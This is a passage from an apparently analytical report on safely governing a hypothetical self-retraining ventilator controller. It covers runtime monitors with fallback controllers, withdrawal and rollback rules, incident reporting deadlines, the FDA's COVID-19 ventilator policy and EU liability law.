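Some failures happen too fast for anyone to approve or veto a change. Runtime assurance handles these by checking a controller's commands while it runs. In the most common design, called Simplex, a complex controller runs the machine, and a simple fallback controller takes over if a simple monitor detects danger. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that they don't have to prove the complex controller is safe, because it keeps control only while the monitor's conditions hold.

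Simplex suits self-modification well. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces it to methods for testing and updating controllers while a system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. A controller could therefore retrain every day under the same verified monitor. However, Hobbs and colleagues assume engineers already have some confidence in the main controller and use the monitor to add to it, so the monitor can't replace the acceptance test.

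Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network in one part of a computer and isolated the monitor and fallback in another, so that a fault in the network or an attack on it could not affect them. In experiments with a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the fallback prevented failures that the neural network would have caused. The same separation would prevent the retrained module from affecting a ventilator's protected parts.

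The monitor must switch before the system reaches the danger point, because recovery takes time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. A car travelling at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. A monitor that takes *t* seconds to react adds *vt*. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop, and half a second's delay adds another 10, so the monitor must start reacting while at least 35 metres remain.

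The same reasoning applies to a ventilator. Suppose a patient's blood oxygen must not drop below 85%, and the fallback needs three minutes to stop a fall. The monitor must switch to the fallback at 88% if oxygen is falling by one percentage point a minute, and at 91% if it is falling by two. An alarm fixed at 88% would be too late for the faster fall. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires the fallback to bring the system back to normal within a deadline, and the system to stay within safe limits in the meantime.

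To set the switching point, engineers need to know which states the fallback can recover from. If they include too many states, the fallback starts too late, and if they include too few, the monitor keeps interrupting a controller that was working properly. Rules that engineers calculate in advance take little computing power but can be overly cautious, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

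Needless interruptions can lead people to switch the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues describe an automatic system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In tests, one pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to save the aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. On the X-15, by contrast, Adams had to remember to switch the adaptive controller off.

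Someone must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. Some systems return it as soon as the danger has passed, but Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between controllers can make a system unstable. On a ventilator, the fallback should keep control until a clinician has found out why the monitor triggered the switch.

A verified fallback is not always available. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace proving the fallback safe beforehand. In one of the paper's simulations, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding. With similar checks, an older version of the ventilator model could perhaps serve as a fallback, but only against dangers that the checks can calculate in time.

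### What the monitor cannot see

Hobbs and colleagues note that a monitor's guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs too much from the model the guarantee depends on. A new disease can create such a difference. If engineers measured the three-minute recovery on ordinary patients and recovery takes six minutes with the new disease, the monitor will switch too late even though it works as designed. Clinicians should therefore measure recovery times in the first patients and widen the margin if necessary.

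The monitor and the controller can also be wrong at the same time. Backup components often fail because of a shared design fault, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different methods or sensors to reduce that risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem when a learned model and the program that evaluates it share data or internal representations.

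Monitors usually check for immediate danger. Driving monitors check for collisions but not whether the car can still complete its journey, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Likewise, every setting on a ventilator could stay within its limits while the patient's lungs slowly got worse. To catch this, clinicians have to review the settings and keep count of the unsafe ones.

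### A rule for withdrawing the new version

During the first day at one hospital, the invented group counts unsafe settings and withdraws the version when the count reaches six. The hospital can't use that rule indefinitely, because even a good version would eventually produce six unsafe settings. For longer use, the hospital can review settings in blocks of 20 and withdraw the version if 4 or more in a block need correction.

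If a version's true unsafe rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* corrections in a block is C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* settings out of 20. Adding this up for *k* = 4 to 20 gives the chance that a block leads to withdrawal. Dividing 20 by that chance gives the average number of settings before withdrawal.

| Version in use (invented figures) | Chance that a block leads to withdrawal | Average settings before withdrawal | Time at one hospital |
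|---|---|---|---|
| Good change, 3% unsafe | 0.3% | About 7,500 | About 15 weeks |
| No better than the unchanged controller, 8% unsafe | 7% | 283 | 4 days |
| Bad change, 20% unsafe | 59% | 34 | 11 hours |
| Bad change, but clinicians miss half of the unsafe settings | 13% | 150 | 2 days |

A bad change therefore makes about seven unsafe settings before the hospital withdraws it. If staff stop the version as soon as they log a fourth correction, instead of finishing the block, the average number of settings made before withdrawal drops from 34 to 28. The rule takes much longer to detect a version that is merely no better than the old one.

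How soon the rule withdraws a bad change depends on how many unsafe settings the clinicians catch. If they catch 83%, as the physicians in the simulated ward did, a bad change runs for about 46 settings. If they catch half, it runs for 150 and makes about 30 unsafe settings. Those physicians also stopped 29% of safe recommendations, and at that rate, even for a good change, about 90% of blocks would lead to withdrawal. Clinicians should therefore count only settings that could injure the patient, not those they would merely have chosen differently.

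Late corrections keep the bad version in use even longer. If each correction reaches the log 12 hours after the setting, the hospital makes another 36 settings before it can act. The bad version then runs for about 70 settings, 14 of them unsafe. If all ten hospitals are using the version and pool their counts, they make 34 settings in little more than an hour, but a 12-hour delay adds 357, for a total of about 390, 78 of them unsafe.

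A limit on unreviewed settings would contain this. For example, the controller could hand over to clinicians whenever 20 settings were waiting for review. Any delay in review could then add at most 20 settings to the average of 34.

A false alarm also becomes more likely as more hospitals apply the rule. Over 72 hours, a single hospital has about a 3% chance of withdrawing a good version. If ten hospitals each apply the rule separately, there is a 25% chance that at least one withdraws it. The group should expect this and let the other hospitals keep using the version while it checks the one that stopped.

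### What rollback cannot restore

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the model. It needs no new approval, since the hospital has already approved that version, and it can take seconds if a copy is ready. But the earlier version may have been failing too. In the invented outbreak, clinicians outperform the original controller, so they should take over wherever there are enough of them. If there are too few clinicians, the original controller is still much better than a bad change.

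Restoring the original model can also discard useful learning. If Monday's change was good and Tuesday's was bad, restoring the original undoes both. At one hospital, this means three or four more unsafe settings a day than restoring Monday's version. The approved versions that testers keep for comparison are therefore also useful for reversing changes, with a note of how each one performed.

A restored model may no longer match the rest of the system. Malomgré and Simoens observe that failures often arise where components running different versions interact. If the provider changed the format of the sensor readings along with the model, the restored model could misread them. A hospital should restore the model, its settings and its data formats as a tested set. Malomgré and Simoens's design also includes checks against rollback, which can stop an attacker from reinstalling an old, vulnerable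 version but could also block a legitimate rollback. The hospital should therefore arrange an authorised exception in advance and test it in a drill.

Patients' readings taken while the bad version was running partly reflect its settings, so a model that retrains on them may learn incorrect patterns. Wang and colleagues warn that errors can persist through updates in this way. The log should record which version made each setting, so that staff can exclude or correct those cases before the next retraining.

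Rollback does not undo injuries, so staff have to examine every patient a bad version treated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests measuring the effects that remain after a system has returned to an earlier state, and what they cost. Suddenly returning to earlier settings could also harm a patient whose body had adjusted to the newer ones. A clinician should therefore be at the bedside when the model changes back, and all ten hospitals may need one at the same time.

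## Reporting changes and ending the permission

Once hospitals are using a changed model to treat patients, they have to tell other people what they changed. When the declaration expires, they also have to decide what happens to the model. Both tasks depend on a good record. A physician examining an injured patient a month later needs to know which version set the ventilator that night, and a regulator deciding whether a version may stay in use needs to know why someone made it.

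### A record that outsiders can follow

Nuclear plants offer a useful model. The eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a US plant that departs from its technical specifications in an emergency to explain the departure in writing within 60 days. The report must be clear to readers who know nuclear plants in general but not that one. It must describe the plant's state beforehand, when events happened, the cause of each failure and how staff discovered it. It must also list similar earlier events and other equipment that could have done the failed equipment's job, and name someone who can answer questions. The eCFR's *§ 53.1640 Licensee event report system* sets the same deadline in the newer reactor rules.

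A record of self-modification needs most of these items and a few more, because a model can change without leaving a visible trace. An outside engineer should be able to rebuild the new version from the record. Retraining usually involves random choices, such as the order of the cases, so the record has to include the random generator's starting number and the list of cases. The hospitals should store both sets of weights with a hash of each, so that investigators can check that the stored file is the one used to treat patients. The record should also list failed attempts, because the more attempts there are, the more likely it is that one passes by luck.

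Here is a completed record for the hypothetical ventilator controller. Every entry is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 3 March, 07:40: clinicians found 17 unsafe settings in a batch of 200 (threshold 10). 09:00: the medical director declared a 72-hour emergency |
| Alternatives | Hospital C had clinicians for 60 of its 71 daily settings. No tested mode suited the disease. The provider could deliver an update in six days |
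| Data | 514 reviewed settings from all ten hospitals for retraining, and 200 others for the test. Case codes attached |
| Version before | 4.2, as approved. Weights and hash stored |
| Version after | 4.2-E1. Small module retrained, nothing else changed. Weights, hash and random starting number stored |
| Test results | First attempt. 5 of 200 settings unsafe (8 allowed), including 1 of 20 for patients with asthma. Largest rise in air pressure: 1.9 centimetres of water |
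| Approver | Senior intensive-care physician at Hospital C, 16:10, for all patients except those with asthma |
| Sites | Hospital C from 16:30 on 3 March. The other nine from 18:00 on 4 March |
| Outcome after 24 hours | 64 settings at Hospital C, 2 of them unsafe. No injuries found |
| Outcome after five days | Physicians scored the test cases again and found 7 unsafe. One patient at Hospital F had a lung injury, cause unknown |
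| End | Declaration expired at 09:00 on 6 March. No new patients after that. 23 existing patients kept the version |

If the group had closed this record after 24 hours, it would show two unsafe settings and no injuries. The record includes the lung injury only because someone had to add another row later. Software can log the versions, times and test scores, but people have to write the reasons and the outcomes.

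### Telling the people who use it

A complete record is little help to a nurse starting a night shift. Clinicians learn from experience when to trust a machine and when to check it, and a change can make that experience misleading. This problem is called *update opacity*. It occurs when expert users can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output than the previous version did for the same input.

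*Update Opacity* describes three reasons a physician may not understand how an update changed a model. Perhaps nobody recorded the relevant information. It may be out of reach, for example in a technical file that the physician has no time to open. Or the physician may read it but find it too technical to use. For example, knowing that retraining changed a network's weights doesn't help a physician treat the next patient.

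The paper proposes that, before the system goes into use, the provider choose measurements such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and divide the possible results into levels. If an update moves the system into a different level, the provider must escalate, for example by restoring the old version or having the system reassessed. If the level stays the same, the provider adds up how far each measurement has moved since the system first went into use, and tells users when the total exceeds a threshold. The paper rejects both staying silent and announcing every update, since people stop reading frequent trivial notices.

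Suppose a good change to the ventilator controller lowers the unsafe rate for the new disease from 8% to 3% but raises it for ordinary patients from 2% to 2.5%. The rates move by a total of 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 percentage points, so with a threshold of 2 points the provider would have to tell the clinicians.

The result depends heavily on what the provider measures. In the paper's example, an update to software that sorts stroke patients slightly improves overall accuracy, but the software recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. A provider that measured only overall accuracy would miss the change for those patients. The paper leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to each provider. It illustrates the method with an imagined case instead of testing it on users.

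The rule also compares each version only with the one first put into use, so restoring the original counts as no change. But for clinicians who have spent six days with the changed version, the unsafe rate for the new disease would jump from 3% back to 8%. The provider should therefore also compare each version with the one staff used last.

The proposal is more convincing on how to tell people about changes. Clinicians would see a short notice on the screen they already use, with a summary one tap away. Managers would get a structured summary and auditors would get the full record. The provider could check who had acknowledged the notice. The draft limits for the ventilators allow at most six changes in six days, so the hospitals can announce every change with little danger of overload. A notice might read: "New version since 16:30. Uses higher air pressure when lungs are elastic. Not for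 patients with asthma."

### How soon to tell the regulator

Existing deadlines range from an hour to several weeks, partly because they start from different events.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant, emergency departure from technical specifications | The departure | 1 hour, then a written report within 60 days of discovery |
| US device trial, emergency departure from the plan | The emergency, for the investigator. Learning of the departure, for the sponsor | 5 working days each |
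| US device trial, minor design change without prior approval | Making the change | 5 working days |
| US device trial, unexpected harmful effect | Learning of the effect | 10 working days for the investigator |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, serious incident | Becoming aware of the incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The one-hour nuclear deadline applies even if the departure harmed nobody. The eCFR gives plants four hours to report a shutdown that their specifications require and eight hours to report a seriously degraded safety barrier, so they must report an authorised emergency departure sooner than either. The eCFR sets the same one-hour deadline for plants licensed under the newer reactor rules.

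The five-day notice of a minor design change in device trials is a closer model for reporting self-modification. The eCFR requires the sponsor to describe the change and summarise the information that prompted it. If the sponsor used its formal design process to assess the change, it must also state that a risk analysis found no new risks and that testing confirmed the design. The eCFR requires separate reports of unexpected harmful effects, so a sponsor can't wait for an injury before reporting the change.

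Article 73, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as those that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Changes alone do not have to be reported, so a controller could change itself six times without anyone having to report it under this article. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation. Article 87 also sets a general reporting deadline of 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat.

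Any emergency permission should copy one rule from Article 73. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for the cause. A system that retrains itself could destroy evidence of the cause even if nobody investigates. Once anyone suspects a serious injury, staff should stop the retraining and save a copy of the current version before they restore an older one.

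In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC lengthened some reporting times to match when it needed the information to act, which is a sensible way to choose a deadline. A health regulator that hears about a new ventilator version could stop it from spreading, warn other hospitals with the same controller, or refuse to renew the declaration. Stopping the spread is the most urgent, because the draft limits let a version spread from one hospital to ten after 24 hours.

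A sensible deadline for notifying the regulator is therefore one hour after a changed version is first used to treat a patient. The regulator would then have 23 hours to object before a bad version could reach a second hospital. A notice sent after five working days would arrive after the 72-hour declaration had expired, and one sent after 15 days would arrive after the renewal had expired too.

The main objection to fast reporting is that staff have patients to look after, so the first notice can be limited to the version, the hospital, the time, the approver, and the telephone number of someone who can stop the controller. The hospitals can send the first day's results before they extend the change, report any withdrawal or suspected injury within an hour, and leave the full record until 30 days after the declaration ends, when most late injuries should have appeared. A one-hour deadline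 also achieves nothing if nobody reads the notice until Monday, so the regulator needs someone on duty with the authority to object.

This schedule would not suit a controller that adjusts one gain many times a second, as the X-15's did. The operator of such a controller could report the range of adjustments once a day and report immediately if the gain reached its limit.

### The FDA's ventilator policy during COVID-19

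The closest real precedent for an emergency permission to change ventilators began in March 2020, when hospitals feared a shortage and suppliers were running out of parts. FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Ventilators and Accessories and Other Respiratory Devices* (2020) announced that the agency did not intend to object if manufacturers made certain changes to already-cleared ventilators without filing the new application those changes normally require. The policy took effect without prior public comment and was to last as long as the declared public health emergency.

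The hardware changes included different motors, batteries and electrical parts, new materials in the tubes that carry gas to the patient, and filters to reduce the spread of the virus. Manufacturers could also change software in three main ways:

- They could alter how the machine delivered breaths, including pressure, volume and flow, in line with any applicable device standard.
- They could add remote monitoring and controls, so that trained staff could adjust a ventilator from outside an isolation room.
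- They could add software that adjusted a patient's oxygen automatically, but only if the FDA had already approved a clinical trial of that software or device.

The policy also covered new uses for existing machines. For example, hospitals could use home ventilators on their wards, treat some patients with devices designed for sleep apnoea, and keep using breathing tubes and filters past their labelled life. The FDA still advised hospitals to use standard, fully featured ventilators wherever possible.

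Each change had to avoid "undue risk in light of the public health emergency", a test with no numerical threshold. FDA recommended that manufacturers check their changes against recognised technical standards, protect any new wireless connections from attack, and label the machines to show how they differed from the cleared version. Manufacturers had to document every change and show FDA the records if it asked, but they didn't have to announce each change when they made it.

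The FDA was strictest about automatic oxygen control, which resembles what the invented controller does, and required a trial that the agency had already approved. In the policy's examples, people at the manufacturer designed each change, and no ventilator retrained itself. The policy is therefore a precedent for letting manufacturers change ventilators quickly, but not for letting ventilators change themselves.

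A limited search found no study of how the modified ventilators performed or how many patients they treated. The extra machines may have saved many lives, and some of the changes may have caused injuries. Manufacturers still had to report harmful events, but some stored their reports because so many employees were absent. In 2023 the FDA was still asking manufacturers which modified devices they had and roughly how many were in circulation. If the policy had required a short notice of each change, it could have started counting in 2020.

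### How the policy ended

The public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023), published that March after a December 2021 draft, gave manufacturers another 180 days. They were to submit any stored reports of harm first. Makers of ventilators and similar equipment were to tell the agency by 9 August whether they planned to apply for clearance. The policy ended on 7 November, more than three and a half years after it began.

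A manufacturer could keep distributing its modified ventilator after that date if the FDA had accepted its application for review by then. It had to stop if the FDA refused the application or did not get answers to its questions in time. The FDA also asked applicants for a plan covering the machines already in hospitals, whether the application was approved or refused.

A manufacturer that didn't apply was supposed to restore the ventilators it had already sold to a cleared version, which could mean reinstalling earlier software. If it didn't restore them, it was supposed to label them as uncleared, and hospitals were not supposed to use them. But reusable equipment that does not keep patients alive, such as infusion pumps, could stay in use with an accurate label. Manufacturers that thought restoration was impossible or bad for public health could discuss alternatives with the FDA.

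Such a deadline is easy to get wrong, as the agency's own ventilator example shows. In the example, the FDA accepts a hypothetical manufacturer's application on 20 December, six weeks after the cut-off, yet the company keeps distributing the ventilator as if it had applied in time. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a hospital that relied on the example would have misunderstood the rule.

In another hypothetical case, the FDA reviews a modified fetal heart monitor and finds software faults in units already in use. The manufacturer can't fix them during the review, so the agency refuses clearance and the manufacturer restores the earlier version. A review after an emergency can therefore find problems that everyone missed while the device was in use.

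### What happens to the changed model

When a 72-hour declaration expires, the ventilator group has three main choices. It can restore the original model, keep the changed one while the provider seeks approval, or keep the changed one only for the patients already on it. The best choice depends on how many patients still have the disease. Suppose the outbreak is fading, a fifth of patients still have the disease, and the changed model is a good one, though 2.5% of its settings for ordinary patients are unsafe.

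| Arrangement after expiry (invented figures) | Unsafe settings per week |
|---|---|
| Original model for everyone | 160 |
| Original for ordinary patients, clinicians for the new disease | 130 |
| Changed model for everyone | 130 |
| Original for ordinary patients, changed model for the new disease | 110 |

Restoring the original is simplest and easiest to enforce, but it can discard an improvement that was saving lives. At the height of the outbreak, a hospital group with too few clinicians would make about 250 more unsafe settings a week with the original than with a good changed version, or about 3,200 more over a 90-day review. The loss could be permanent if the provider decides an application costs too much. A manufacturer that left the market in 2023 was to restore its modified ventilators to their original form, however well they had worked, unless it persuaded the FDA to accept an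 alternative.

Keeping the changed version during a review avoids that loss, but it can turn a temporary permission into a permanent one. A provider whose product is already in use has little reason to hurry the review. Staff get used to the new version, the old one starts to seem riskier, and the next extension looks like a formality. Meanwhile, the disease may disappear. In this example, if the hospitals use the changed model for everyone, it makes more unsafe settings than the original once fewer than about 9% of patients have the disease.

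The evidence that justified a few days of use is also too weak to justify months. Suppose the changed model has a lethal flaw that affects one setting in 1,000. A test on 200 cases would miss it about four times in five. During a declaration and one renewal, the ten hospitals would make about 4,300 settings, and the flaw would affect about four. In 90 days they would make about 64,000, and it would affect about 64. The provider should therefore keep testing the version for as long as it is in use. The provider must also not retrain it, because the regulator would then be reviewing a version that the hospitals no longer use.

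Letting existing patients keep the changed version protects those who are stable on it and might be harmed by a sudden change. This exception should also end by itself. If patients spend ten days on a ventilator on average, with the same chance of coming off each day, half will have come off after a week and about 95% after a month. But the group could grow, because a physician who has seen the changed version work will want it for the next patient too, and "patients who depend on it" can come to mean everyone with the disease. Staff would also notice a fault later as the number of patients falls, because they would need longer to collect each block of 20 settings.

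The permission should settle these questions before the emergency, when nobody yet has a favourite version. For the invented group, the rule might read:

1. When the declaration expires, the changed version accepts no new patients. Clinicians treat new patients with the disease wherever there are enough of them, and the original model treats everyone else.
2. The medical director lists the patients already on the changed version. They may keep it for up to 14 days if a physician confirms each day that switching would be more dangerous. Nobody may add a name to the list.
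3. The regulator may allow the version for new patients with the disease if the provider has applied for approval. The provider reports the number of unsafe settings every week.
4. That permission ends after 90 days, or at once if the regulator refuses the application or the provider misses a deadline. Only the regulator may extend it, after seeing new evidence.
5. If nobody makes a decision, the changed version stops.

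A provider with a predetermined change control plan should put this rule in the plan, so that hospitals know whether they can lawfully keep using the changed version after the declaration expires. Even when hospitals restore the original version, the provider should keep the changed weights and the full record. It can then test the changed version properly and apply to add it as a fixed mode, in case the disease comes back.

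## Deciding who answers for harm

A patient whose lungs were injured by a ventilator controller that had changed its own model may want an explanation, money for treatment and lost earnings, and someone to blame. Different people may have to answer for each. The provider's engineers may be the only people who can explain why the retrained module set a high pressure. An insurer may pay, and an inquiry may find that nobody did anything wrong.

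Explaining a harm takes knowledge and records. The law can require a company to pay for harm even if it was not at fault, but blame is fair only if a person could have known of the danger and acted differently. When explanation, payment and blame are tied together, an engineer who could be sued over an explanation has a reason to say little, and a patient whose compensation depends on finding a culprit may wait years for it. International rules on air accidents avoid some of these problems by separating the safety investigation from any proceedings about blame or liability.

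When a system fails, people expect an account of what happened, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complexity makes it harder to work out who is responsible. A permission can set out in advance who will explain what. The provider would explain how the new version came about, the hospital why it approved that version and how it monitored it, and the ministry why it set the limits where it did.

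### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that when machines keep learning while in use, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

1. People are responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect. The operator therefore answers for normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual.
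3. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, depending on what it encounters there. The manufacturer can't predict the result, and no manual can describe it to the operator.
4. Supervision doesn't restore control, because the machine may work too fast for a person or have information that the person lacks.
5. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

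In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the learning program correctly, and nobody programmed the lift to ignore him. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so Matthias doesn't count them as ordinary product faults.

One reply is that the argument treats payment and blame alike. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but many laws make a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it could not have prevented the defect. The company earns money from the product and can spread the cost through its prices. Matthias partly accepts this distinction, since he describes taxes and insurance as ways of sharing the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

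Another reply is that people can control a machine without predicting its every action. An owner who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite, but is still responsible if it bites one. The ventilator provider can't predict the retrained weights, but it chooses which part can retrain, how much the pressure may change and which test the new version must pass.

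Responsibility rarely depends on a guarantee about the individual case. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as a basis for it, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will. But a surgeon who knows that an operation kills 2% of patients is responsible for recommending it and for explaining the risk, without knowing which patients will die. Similarly, officials who permit self-modification with a 10% chance of a bad change are responsible for taking that risk, even though they can't foresee which version will be bad.

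The fifth step is also weak for ventilators, because clinicians can often take over. It holds only where there are too few clinicians to do so. Matthias describes a similar case, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no specialist to check it. If everyone involved in such a case acts reasonably and a patient is still injured, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The responsibility gap is real in that situation, but it concerns only blame, and the patient still needs compensation from someone.

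### The person nearest the machine

In practice, one person may get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the aircraft made them harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It started again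 whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, the failure counts as the pilot's error. The US regulation that lets pilots break flight rules in an emergency also makes them directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

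A French court later moved the blame for the Flight 447 crash from the pilots to Air France and Airbus. On 21 May 2026, 17 years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court found that the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. DW reported that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, and that both said they would appeal. In *AF447 flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the judgment contradicts the prosecutors' submissions and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to drop the case.

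In another of Elish's cases, an Uber test car, a Volvo, hit and killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were off while that software drove. The safety driver may have been watching a television programme. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish chose a few well-known accidents and studied mainly how the press and official reports described them, so the paper doesn't show how often this happens. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer, not the technicians, took the blame. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it.

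The physician who approves a new version of ventilator software is easy to blame if it causes harm, because the physician's name is on the record, the decision looks like a free choice, and an outbreak attracts immediate attention. But the physician didn't train the model, choose the test or write the limits, and may have had only one page to read at midnight. Even in the simulated ward, physicians missed about one in six unsafe recommendations. Nguyen and colleagues find that learned models are gradually replacing people in checking changes in robots. If the same happens with hospital software, physicians will know even less about the changes they approve.

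A permission can make the approver responsible only for what the approver controls. The approver should answer for reading the page, judging the sample cases honestly and refusing when in doubt. The provider should answer for the accuracy of the figures on the page, and the people who set the pass mark should answer for the risk it allows. The hospital must not penalise an approver for refusing. But approvers should not be protected from all responsibility, because an approver with nothing to answer for could sign without reading.

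### What EU law makes the provider pay for

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even without proof of fault. It covers software. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A ventilator controller sold before then stays under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software.

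Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The directive's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. They add that life-sustaining devices raise particularly high expectations of safety, and that warnings can't make a defective product safe. So in the EU, a manufacturer can't use Matthias's third step as an excuse for refusing to pay.

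Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. The directive removes this defence for software, updates and substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer controls a modification if it makes, authorises or consents to it. Under the recitals, it also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. If the ventilator provider wrote the retraining procedure and the hospital followed it, the provider authorised the change and should expect to pay.

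The provider can also try to prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew, could not have revealed the defect. This defence suits a new disease unusually well, but the relevant time includes the whole period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control. If physicians in one hospital discover on the third day of an outbreak that the controller misreads elastic lungs, the provider can hardly claim on the fourth day that nobody could have known. The directive also allows countries to abolish this defence, at least for some products.

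Patients still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a patient has a plausible claim, the court can order the provider or hospital it is suing to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A device without the logs that the law requires is one example.
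- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) point out in *EU Trends and Developments* that failing to meet the safety requirements of the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation also counts towards a finding of defect.

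The link to the injury may be the hardest part to prove, because the new disease can damage lungs by itself. Suppose 4% of patients suffer lung injury with safe ventilator settings and 6% with settings from a bad version of the model. The version causes a third of the injuries in the second group, but nobody can tell which ones. The directive doesn't specify whether a one-in-three chance makes the version a "likely" cause.

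### When a hospital becomes the manufacturer

A hospital that changes the system can take on the provider's liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The hospital then owes patients the same compensation as the original company would, unless it proves that the defect lay in a part it didn't change.

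The wording leaves unclear whether a hospital can modify a connected device outside the provider's control while the provider can still send it updates. The more sensible reading is that it can, if the provider did not control that particular modification, since otherwise the rule would hardly ever apply to modern software. It is also unclear whether a hospital that alters a controller already in use "puts it into service". The recitals suggest that it does, because they treat a substantially modified system as new from the moment of the change, even when the change comes from the system's own learning.

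Retraining that the provider planned for is not a substantial modification, so a retrained controller sold in 2025 would stay under the 1985 directive. Oddly, an unplanned change to the same controller could bring it under the new directive, which is more generous to patients.

The AI Act has a similar rule in Article 25. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system. This will matter for medical devices from August 2028. As the provider, the hospital would need a new conformity assessment, technical documentation and a risk management system, which it could hardly arrange during an outbreak. The original provider would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but would generally still have to share information about it.

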